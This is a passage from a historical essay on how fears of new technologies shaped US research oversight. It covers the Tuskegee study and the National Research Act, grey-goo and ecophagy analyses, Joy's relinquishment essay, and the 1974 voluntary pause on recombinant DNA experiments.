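# How fears of emerging technologies shaped the creation of research oversight institutions

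## What research oversight is and where it came from

Research oversight consists of the rules and committees that decide whether research may go ahead, and on what terms. It includes hospital boards that read the plan for a drug trial before the first patient enrols, and funding agencies that refuse money to laboratories without the right safety equipment. In the United States, most of these rules and committees date from the 1970s or later. In several cases, scientists or members of the public grew afraid of what a new technology might do, and a committee, a set of guidelines or a programme of studies followed. This happened with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), with nanotechnology, and with experiments on dangerous pathogens. How useful these precedents are to anyone who wants similar bodies for artificial intelligence depends on whether the fear produced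 the institutions or merely came before them.

A product regulator judges whether something, such as a medicine, is fit to sell, whereas research oversight applies to the experiment, often years before there is anything to sell. The two overlap in medicine, because a drug has to be tested on people before it can become a product. The US Food and Drug Administration, a product regulator, therefore has its own rules for trials. Williams's analysis for the Congressional Research Service, *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, treats these rules separately from the Common Rule, the regulation that covers research on people when a federal agency pays for it.

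Professional ethics is what a profession expects of its own members. It can be demanding, but nobody outside the laboratory has to approve the research. *Report on Charge III* (Katz, Brown and colleagues, 1973), written for a government inquiry into a syphilis study, gives an example of what goes wrong. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964) held that a research subject should be free to withdraw at any time, but the American Medical Association's guidelines of 1966 had no such clause. A doctor who noticed the discrepancy had nowhere to take it. The report calls such codes "unelaborated tablets of exhortation".

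### The levers

American research oversight has relied most on conditions attached to funding. Under *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) could not give a grant or contract to a project that put human subjects at risk until a committee at the applicant's own institution had reviewed and approved it. This condition mattered because HEW funded so much research. According to Frankel's *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (1972), HEW's research arm, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), supplied about 53% of all federal support for medical research in 1970, and slightly over 30% of its roughly 11,000 grants involved human subjects. A funding condition can also affect research that the funder doesn't pay for. Katz and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of review committees looked at all clinical research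 in their institutions, whoever was paying. This wider review was voluntary, though, and an institution that takes no federal money can decide against it.

The *National Research Act* (1974), the main American law on research oversight, worked mostly through federal funding, although a statute can in principle bind everyone. It required any institution that applied for the relevant grants to have a review board. Its one outright prohibition, a temporary bar on research on living human fetuses except to help the fetus survive, applied only to research that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare conducted or supported, so it did not cover privately funded laboratories.

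Institutions such as universities add their own rules for staff, which can include conditions that no agency requires. The remaining source of control is the opinion of other scientists, who decide what journals publish and whose work is respected. Peer pressure can be strong. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists everywhere observed it. The same history adds that NIH funded the vast majority of such projects and could withhold support, so it is hard to say how much scientists' later compliance was a matter of conscience.

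### Three kinds of fear

An accident is a harm that nobody intends, such as a technician catching the organism under study or a flask breaking. The damage may be grave, but it is limited. Misuse happens when the research goes exactly to plan and somebody else then uses the results to hurt people. A runaway hazard is a harm that, once started, spreads by itself and that nobody can stop.

Accidents, misuse and runaway hazards overlap. A bacterial infection in one technician is an accident, but it becomes a runaway hazard if it spreads from the technician to the rest of the city. The distinction still matters because the three call for different remedies. Sealed rooms and protective clothing help against accidents but do little against misuse, since a misuser usually wants knowledge, which journal articles make public. Compensation and lawsuits suit losses that can be measured afterwards. They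 are nearly useless against a runaway hazard, as is the usual practice of writing a rule after something has gone wrong once. This makes the runaway hazard an appealing argument for acting early, on very little evidence.

In each case, people start to argue for rules while the harm is still conjecture. The review of research on human subjects is a useful contrast because it developed in response to injuries that researchers had already inflicted.

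### Before 1974

Frankel's study is unusually free of hindsight because he wrote it before the scandal that dominates later accounts and interviewed the officials who had made the policy. He found that before 1950, no federal or state statute specifically regulated experiments on people. The existing law came from malpractice suits. An English court in 1767 and a New York court in 1871 both treated departure from accepted treatment as recklessness. In 1935 the Supreme Court of Michigan accepted that medicine could not progress without some experimentation, and allowed it if the patient knew and consented and the method did not stray too far from the usual one.

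Committee review began inside NIH. When NIH opened its research hospital, the Clinical Center, in 1953, it was about to experiment on healthy volunteers, a practice the courts had barely considered. Many of the volunteers were members of religious groups who served as a duty of their faith. NIH issued rules for what it called group consideration. Every project with healthy volunteers went to a Clinical Research Committee. Projects with patients went there only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice, because officials thought it intrusive to come between doctor and patient. Katz and colleagues describe the 1953 rule as covering all human research at the Center, but Frankel's account is more detailed and probably safer to rely on. *Behind Closed Doors*, Stark's history of ethics review boards, traces the first one to this committee.

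Research that NIH funded elsewhere had no such check. Panels of scientists judged each application's merit, but nobody required them to apply any particular ethical principles. In February 1966, Surgeon General William Stewart told institutions with Public Health Service grants that a committee of the investigator's colleagues must first review the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of getting consent, and the balance of risk and benefit. The Service extended prior review to its own staff's research in 1967, and in 1971 HEW widened the policy to everything it supported, medical or not. More than 700 institutions had set up committees by the time Katz and colleagues reported.

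There had been warnings. The same report lists the injection of cancer cells into elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital and the deliberate infection of mentally disabled children with hepatitis at Willowbrook. In 1966, Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia research, charged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that unethical procedures were "not uncommon".

### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

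On 25 July 1972 the *Washington Star* published a report by Jean Heller of the Associated Press, based on disclosures by the whistleblower Peter Buxtun, about a Public Health Service study of untreated syphilis. Since 1932 the Service had been observing hundreds of Black men with the disease around Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers withheld effective treatment from the men and did not obtain their informed consent. The study was not secret. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the researchers had published updates on their findings in the medical literature. Peer opinion did not stop the study in forty years, and neither did the 1967 rule on the Service's own research, which on paper applied to it.

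HEW announced an inquiry within a month, and the panel delivered its final report in April 1973. Katz and colleagues, who wrote the part on existing policy, called prior review by committee an important advance and wanted to keep it, but complained that it worked badly. The standards were vague, consent was often a formality, committees neglected projects once they had approved them, and HEW had no effective way to enforce its own policy. The group asked Congress for a permanent National Human Investigation Board, independent of HEW, with authority over all federally supported research on people. They argued that an agency that both conducts and funds research cannot police it dispassionately.

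The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW, 1973) acted first, proposing regulations that October with sanctions for institutions that failed to comply. HEW received more than 500 criticisms. Many institutions objected to the requirement for outside committee members, who they said would be hard to find and could delay business by not attending. HEW dropped the rule that an outside member had to be present for a quorum, but it still required committees to have outside members as a protection against "insular or parochial committee attitudes". It published the final rules on 30 May 1974.

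Six weeks later, on 12 July, President Nixon signed the National Research Act, which had passed the Senate by 72 to 14 and the House by 311 to 10. It gave review boards a basis in statute and created a national commission of eleven members to identify the ethical principles behind them. Exactly five of the eleven had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers could not form a majority. Instead of the independent board, Congress provided for a permanent advisory council chaired by the HEW Secretary, which was never formed. The law professor Alexander Capron, commenting on The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* (2024), an essay by Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, explains that HEW's leaders thought a later presidential commission had made the council unnecessary.

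The boards themselves lasted, and Rothstein and Wolf put their number at about 2,300 in 2023. Federal officials inspect only a small fraction of them in any year. The boards seldom stop a study. Stark, who observed three of them, said in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (Rubenstein, 2012) that boards approve studies with modifications about 95 percent of the time.

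These boards were created in response to injuries that had already happened. The argument was about who should have the authority to protect others like the injured men, and nobody had to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. A board therefore protects the people enrolled in a study, and the Common Rule, the successor to HEW's regulations, forbids it to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Katz and colleagues had already noticed a related gap in 1973, when they found that HEW's policy for grants had no provision for people outside a study, such as anyone who might catch syphilis from an untreated subject. A board of this type could approve an experiment that met every consent requirement but had a real chance of starting an epidemic. Accidents that spread beyond the laboratory, misuse and runaway hazards needed a different kind of oversight.

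### Testing whether a fear shaped an institution

Four tests help show whether a fear led to the creation of an oversight institution, since timing alone is not enough. The fear must have come first, and the founding documents should cite it. The institution's design should address that particular fear rather than a general worry about science. The fear should also explain the institution's creation better than rival causes do, namely the threat of legislation, liability, economic competition, and a profession's interest in running its own affairs.

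Few people doubt that the Tuskegee study led to oversight of human-subjects research. *Commemorating the 50th Anniversary of the National Research Act* (Lau 2024), written from the federal office that oversees review boards, calls the Act a direct response to public outrage over Tuskegee. The timing fits for the Act but not for the review committee, which NIH had already been using for nineteen years when the story broke. Tuskegee explains why committee review became law in 1974, but it explains much less about why committees were doing the reviewing.

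The documents offer limited evidence about what caused the rules. The Act never mentions Tuskegee, and its first half is about fellowships for young scientists. HEW's preamble opens by describing the rules as a codification of existing policy. Officials choose reasons that will read well, so whether a document mentions an event doesn't settle whether that event caused the rules. Institutional accounts of this history are also sometimes wrong. Stark began studying the subject after finding that training manuals for review boards traced American research ethics to the Nuremberg Code, the principles set out at the trial of Nazi doctors, while historians were explaining why the Code had so little effect on American medicine.

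The design of the oversight system addresses the failures of the Tuskegee syphilis study in Alabama fairly well. It includes rules on consent and outside members on review boards, but Congress left out the independence from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare that the inquiry into the study had considered essential.

Causes other than fear of new technology appear throughout this history. Frankel noted that courts would probably judge an experiment by whatever standards the profession had adopted, which gave doctors a legal motive to adopt some, and he quotes Stewart's hope that the policy would avoid "direct federal intervention, case by case". Capron says that HEW issued its 1974 rules while "scrambling to demonstrate to Congress that legislation was not needed". Congress was threatening to legislate partly because of Tuskegee. A fear or a scandal can shape an institution by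 prompting such a threat, so finding one does not settle whether fear was a cause. That depends on what the legislators were worried about, and whether the institution would have looked the same if they had been worried about something else.

Two weeks after Nixon signed the Act, *Science* printed the letter that asked biologists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. The cases run in this order:

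| Date | Event | Harm at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1971 | NIH and HEW build up committee review of research on people | Injury to research subjects |
| 1972–1974 | Tuskegee disclosure; HEW rules; National Research Act | Proven abuse |
| 1974–1976 | Pause on recombinant DNA experiments; Asilomar conference; NIH guidelines | Accident and runaway hazard, both conjectured |
| 2003 | US nanotechnology law | Runaway hazard, among other concerns |
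| 2000s onwards | Review of dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also do harm | Misuse and accident |
| 2020s | Oversight of AI research takes shape | Accident, misuse and runaway hazard |

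## The runaway hazard: self-replication and loss of control

Controls on research that has not yet hurt anyone are hard to justify from experience. People who have asked for them have often relied instead on an argument about runaway hazards, with roughly these premises:

1. The thing can copy itself, or feed its own reaction, from what it finds around it.
2. Nothing outside it (shortage, heat, natural enemies, human countermeasures) stops it in time.
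3. One release is enough to start it.

If all of this is true, nobody can learn from the first accident, so the controls have to be in place before the research begins. Engineers could learn to build safer boilers partly by studying ones that burst, because each explosion ended quickly and other engineers survived to examine the wreckage.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They would justify banning the use of the technology, but they justify controlling research only if an experiment could itself cause the release, or if the knowledge gained would let someone else cause one.

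The argument also applies to chain reactions, and physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the usual examples are organisms and machines that reproduce. Concern about such machines predates nanotechnology. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the first scientists to raise the safety problem. Dyson predicted self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture. The example now cited most often dates from 1986.

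### Sixty-eight billion replicators in ten hours

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he imagined a machine smaller than a living cell, with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors supply the arm with molecules, and a tape, read mechanically like punched paper, controls where it puts them. Drexler reckoned that a complete replicator, with several arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be cautious. He assumed it would assemble a million atoms a second, about as fast as a quick enzyme processes molecules. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, close to the time a bacterium needs to divide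 in good conditions.

If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and only the original does any building, it makes 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also starts building as soon as it is complete, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, in the same time.

If the replicators are mostly carbon, the 68 billion present after ten hours weigh little more than a milligram, and somebody who looked into the bottle then might well see nothing wrong. About eight more hours of doubling brings them to a ton, which agrees with Drexler's remark that they would reach that weight in less than a day.

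More generally, growth from a starting mass *m* to a final mass *M* takes *T* × log₂(*M*/*m*), where *T* is the doubling time. The starting mass has little effect because it is inside the logarithm. Releasing a thousand replicators instead of one saves ten doublings, which is under three hours. The claim that one release is enough rests on this arithmetic. Growth time is proportional to the doubling time, so a replicator that is ten times slower takes ten times as long to reach any given size.

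Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and he expected these to run out long before the doubling produced astronomical numbers. The greater danger would come from a replicator that could survive outside the bottle. Elsewhere in the book, he described artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. He wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". This outcome became known as grey goo.

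The leap from the bottle to the biosphere assumes that replicators find energy and raw material wherever they go, that they can get rid of their waste heat, and that their copies work. The last assumption matters less than one might expect. If half of all copies are defective, the population grows by half every 1,000 seconds instead of doubling, and after ten hours there are about 2 million working replicators instead of 68 billion. They reach 68 billion some seven hours later. Errors end the process only if the average replicator breaks down before it has made one working copy. Energy, material and heat are more serious obstacles, but nobody published a systematic attempt to quantify them until fourteen years after Drexler's book.

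### How fast could it go?

Robert Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, published the first quantitative analysis of how self-replicating nanomachines might consume the living environment, which he called "ecophagy", in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, had several reservations about the analysis but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often lacked them.

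Freitas first calculated how fast replicators could spread without limits, before adding obstacles. He put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and its copying time at about 100 seconds, a tenth of Drexler's figure. With food everywhere and no heat problem, the descendants of one such machine could turn all the carbon in living things into more machines in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

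Living matter would be a better feedstock for replicators than ordinary rock because it supplies both fuel and carbon, while rock contains far too little usable energy to run them. Even so, diamond-like machinery stores more energy than the wood or protein it is made from, so chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything. Scarce elements could also slow replication. The published designs for such machines contained much more sulphur than living things do, and collecting enough of it might make a replicator take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Freitas thought a better choice of materials could reduce the delay for some of the other scarce elements. He also thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a replicator much simpler than an omnivore, such as one that ate only tyre rubber and road tar.

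Distance slows an accidental release more than a deliberate one. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. A release at that many sites would have to be deliberate, so the very fast scenarios describe an attack.

Heat is the tightest limit in most of Freitas's scenarios. Building a product releases energy, and he took 100 megajoules per kilogram as a realistic figure for the designs then being considered. If too many replicators work at once, they warm the planet. He calculated how quickly they could complete the last doubling, in which they consume the second half of the biosphere, without raising the average surface temperature above a chosen level. His simplified Earth has no greenhouse effect and starts at about 8 °C.

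| Surface temperature reached | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 27 °C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100 °C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

The first row is the source of Freitas's best-known result, that ecophagy slow enough to add only about 4 °C would take about 20 months. That figure seems to cover only the last doubling. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, which helps his case. The right-hand column shows how much the results depend on efficiency. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and Freitas replied that no known design came near it.

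Freitas concluded that the heat replicators generate would give warning of them. Fast replicators would produce enough heat to be detected early, while slower ones would leave time to respond. Very slow ones might escape thermal detection, but they would need many years and would be competing with regrowth. He estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year just to outpace it. The speeds in the table should not be read as safe, because a planet at boiling point would be dead even if the replicators had not consumed all its biomass.

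One of Freitas's own scenarios casts doubt on this conclusion. He considered a replicator that floats in the air, takes its carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. It would need a thick graphite shield to keep ultraviolet light from breaking it before it had made enough copies. After 1.85 days, these replicators could block 1% of sunlight, about the least that instruments of the time could measure. They could block all of it after 2.0 days, leaving three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggested that improved dust monitors might detect them much earlier, and that a million sites worldwide could each release 88 kilograms of tiny non-replicating machines with nets to sweep the air. Neither the monitors nor the machines existed. Throughout the paper, adequate defence means defence with nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

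The analysis weakens the premise that nothing could stop a runaway replicator in time, but it assumes that people have prepared. It is therefore only partly reassuring, and it supports early work on detection and defence. Freitas accepted this. He thought a replicator able to eat the biosphere was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", since it would take a long and deliberate effort to design, but he still called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators. He exempted computer simulations, and also biological work on the ground that NIH's guidelines already covered it. By 2000, a nanotechnologist could treat the oversight of recombinant DNA as the existing model and ask for stricter controls on work it did not cover.

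### Joy and the case for relinquishment

Freitas's work followed a much more widely read essay in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us*, in which Joy (2000) argued that some research should not be done. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon. When he heard in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, he went back to the book and found that he had forgotten most of its long section on dangers.

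Joy's argument covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, all of which could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where self-copying programs were already familiar. He regarded those programs as a nuisance that could at worst take down a network, but he feared replication in the physical world.

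Joy rejected the obvious alternatives. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines that would act as a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He also cited David Forrest's argument that strict liability would in theory amount to a ban, since no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

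Joy saw relinquishment as the only option left, by which he meant restricting development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that enforcement would be harder for the new technologies. Biological weapons had been mostly a military matter, but companies were developing these technologies for sale. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside private laboratories and on computer networks. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

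Joy's essay is more convincing about the danger than about the remedy. He never said which experiments should stop, or who would decide. His precedent is also weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and went on running a large secret biological weapons programme. He expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers within about twenty years, and it has not happened. This doesn't refute his argument about what would follow if someone built one, but it does suggest that a general ban in 2000 would have given up a lot for protection against a distant event.

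Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, answered him that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response than giving them up. Freitas and Merkle objected more sharply, expecting attempts to block the research to fail and only responsible groups to obey. A ban would therefore hold back the people building defences more than the people they needed to defend against.

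The strength of this reply depends on how hard it is to build a replicator. If a lone enthusiast could do it, a ban would be almost useless and defences would be urgent. If it takes a large, skilled team years of work, as Freitas believed, there are fewer laboratories to watch and a ban looks more practical. Freitas also called for a moratorium, which suggests that he and Joy disagreed more about how much to forbid than about whether to forbid anything. A narrow ban on machines that feed and replicate in the open would still allow nearly all of nanotechnology, including the research that might produce a defence.

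Joy's essay influenced campaigners more than laboratories. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that it introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, later demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

### Factories that stay on the desk

In 2004 Drexler tried to calm fears of the runaway replicator scenario he had made famous. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that nobody who wants to manufacture things has any reason to build a runaway replicator, though they did not claim that physics forbids one.

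The early proposals had borrowed from biology. One assembler is too small to make anything useful, so it would copy itself until there were trillions, which would then all be put to work. Phoenix and Drexler instead proposed a factory, with nanoscale machinery fixed in place inside a box. Productive capacity can still grow exponentially, because a factory can make the parts for a second factory. But the machinery can't move about, use natural materials or mutate by small steps, and it depends on its owner for prepared chemicals, power and instructions. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a newspaper article about the paper, Drexler (2004) compared the factory to a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, as mobile as a desktop printer.

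A machine designed this way needs purified feedstock, so it can't copy itself from what it finds around it and overrun a forest. This is a better safeguard than the one Freitas offered, which depends on satellites detecting a hot spot in time. It also doesn't make manufacturing less efficient, because on Phoenix and Drexler's account the factory is the simpler and more efficient method. Drexler had a stake in the matter, but one can check the engineering argument without trusting his motives. He complained that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and had led researchers in other fields called nanotechnology to deny that his machines were possible. His main opponent in that dispute was the chemist Richard Smalley.

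The argument from incentives applies much less to someone who wants to cause harm. Phoenix and Drexler acknowledged that a determined builder might, with great difficulty, make a dangerous replicator, and they held that building one should be prohibited. They were more worried about weapons that don't replicate, which would be easier to make and more attractive to armies. Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies while competing with one another. His main concern had moved from the runaway hazard to misuse. Factory design can't do much to prevent misuse, because the owner who supplies the instructions may be the one misusing the factory.

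The factory solution does not help biologists either. Nanotechnologists can choose to design machines that do not reproduce, but genetic engineers start with organisms that already do, and they usually need them to multiply. The same difficulty arises today with mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Biologists can weaken an organism so that it dies outside the laboratory, keep it behind physical barriers, or decline to make it. They already faced this choice in 1974, twelve years before grey goo appeared in a book.

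### Loss of control without replication

People also describe technologies that don't replicate themselves as out of control. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this older complaint in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described how large technical systems can come to limit people's remaining choices, even though people chose each part of them. He did not think machines had wills of their own. Unintended consequences accumulate, and people adjust to them. Winner called one form of this "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they already have. For instance, planners in a city that has spread out along its motorways will tend to judge the next transport plan by how well it serves cars.

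Winner's reading of *Frankenstein* is far from the runaway argument. He emphasized that Victor Frankenstein fled from the creature and took no responsibility for how it would live in the world, whereas the usual reading faults him for making it. The remedy for that failing is to keep caring for a technology after inventing it, which a ban on inventing it would not teach anyone to do.

Joy's essay mixes both kinds of fear. The passage that first disturbed him was one he found in a book by Kurzweil and then learned was by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better, until society is so complicated that switching the machines off would be suicidal. It doesn't mention replicators. Joy's account of the atomic bomb is similar. American scientists began the project for fear that Hitler would get the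 bomb first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test was nearly ready.

The two problems call for different institutions. Before a runaway hazard is released, somebody can postpone, contain or refuse a particular experiment. Autonomous technology in Winner's sense has no moment of release. It grows out of thousands of investments and habits, most of them sensible at the time, and nobody can measure its growth in doublings. A committee that reviews research proposals could be right to approve every one and still have no effect on it.

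## The voluntary pause: recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. A bacterium with new genes could not harm anyone until someone made it, so they still had time to wait. In July 1974, a small group of these biologists asked all the others to join a voluntary pause, an agreement among researchers to stop certain experiments for a time, without legal force.

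People often use "moratorium" to mean a ban, a funding suspension or a voluntary pause, but the three differ in what happens to a researcher who won't go along. A legislature or regulator imposes a ban, and the state can prosecute someone who breaks it. In a funding suspension, a funder refuses to pay for one kind of experiment and can withdraw a grant, but researchers who don't depend on that money are free to carry on. Someone who ignores a voluntary pause risks little more than losing colleagues' respect. But scientists can start a pause with a letter, and it can reach laboratories in countries whose governments have done nothing.

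### The experiment Paul Berg called off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to find out how genes work in mammals. He planned to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and many people had already been exposed to it through contaminated polio vaccine from some early batches. Janet Mertz, who joined Berg's laboratory as a graduate student in December 1970, worked on the reverse experiment, which was to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli* and let the bacteria copy them.

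When Mertz described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed enough to telephone Berg. Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the controversy, reports in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so if the virus could cause cancer in people, the bacterium might copy the viral genes as it multiplied and spread them uncontrollably from one person to the next.

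Berg was outraged at first. In the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Mertz remembers him asking who "this kook" was. He then consulted colleagues and found that nobody had data to settle the matter. He later explained that he would have taken the risk if only he had been exposed, but he doubted he had the right to take it for the people around him. That autumn he put off the step that worried Pollack, and he never went back to it.

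Accounts of this episode disagree about whether Berg's laboratory planned to put its hybrid DNA into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine says that Berg had not planned to. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz to show that she was preparing to do so. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of mythmaking in the genetic engineering debate, says that Berg's team did get the virus's genes into *E. coli*, although Berg had called off that step.

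Berg could stop this experiment on his own, but he kept raising the issue with other people. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European debate, describes a summer school in Sicily in 1971 where about eighty people drank beer and argued about the hazards of genetic engineering until midnight. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the dangers of tumour virus research. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. The meeting's published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

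### The Gordon Conference and the Berg letter

The technique was meanwhile becoming much easier. Mertz had found a way to join DNA with two enzymes instead of six, and she thought a bright high school student could now do what only Stanford could have done before. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, then developed an even simpler method. They used it to put a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium and can often pass to others, into *E. coli*. The plasmid carried genes for antibiotic resistance. When Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

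With only half a day of the conference left, two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards. The chairs gave the subject about half an hour the next morning. The participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and agreed to publish the request. The Singer–Söll letter mentioned possible health benefits and warned that the new hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public, but it didn't ask anyone to stop making them.

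The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put toad DNA into *E. coli*, where it was active. In Yi's account, this experiment changed the mood because it increased both the fear of dangerous genes crossing between species and the hope of using bacteria to make drugs. Berg recalled Norton Zinder, one of the group, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

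They did tell them. The Berg letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, and also in *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings*. In Fredrickson's summary it made four recommendations:

1. Scientists throughout the world should defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria plasmids with antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those strains did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
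2. They should weigh carefully any plan to link other animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses.
3. NIH should set up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from many countries should meet early in 1975 to discuss what to do next.

The deferral was to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. There is good evidence that fear explains the pause. The fear came first, the letter states it openly, and the two deferred types of experiment are the ones most likely to produce the feared results.

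### Why the pause held

There were no known violations of the pause, although nobody inspected laboratories to confirm that scientists everywhere kept to it. But there are signs that people took it seriously. When the letter came out, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his ongoing experiments of the first type and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Cohen and Boyer, who led the field and had a good deal to lose, signed the letter.

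Molecular biologists did not always keep such promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, worked on hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus and was reluctant to share them with anyone who would not agree to take precautions. In 1971 Watson, then director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed for him the ways he could be made to hand them over. NIH eventually adopted Lewis's idea of a signed memorandum, but Fredrickson records that some of the researchers who signed it did not comply. The 1974 pause therefore probably succeeded more because of the scientists' circumstances than because of their character.

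Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and the scientists in them knew one another. They also had little to gain by breaking the pause, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and the paper would have revealed the violation.

NIH's control over funding also helped sustain the pause, including at some European laboratories that had NIH grants. NIH had not suspended anything, but few researchers would have wanted to explain a violation in their next grant application.

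The pause was short and narrow. Seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and in that time biologists could still do any experiment the letter didn't cover. They also knew from the letter that the pause was supposed to end with a meeting early in 1975. Anyone tempted to go ahead had only to wait until then, whereas a violation might have led to harsher rules for everybody.

The voluntary pause did not stop people from making commercial plans. In November 1974 Stanford filed for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique, and Yi notes that Berg already knew about these efforts. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it ensure that users worked safely. Yi finds little evidence that it did, since the later race to clone the insulin gene included a breach of the safety rules at Boyer's university.

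The later response to CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, suggests how much these circumstances mattered. *Trust in Science* compares this response with the Berg letter. Scientists again talked informally, published a call to hold off on certain uses, and then held a large conference. But CRISPR had spread to many laboratories, and the call for restraint on editing human embryos intended for pregnancy had no end date. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited.

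### Four days in February

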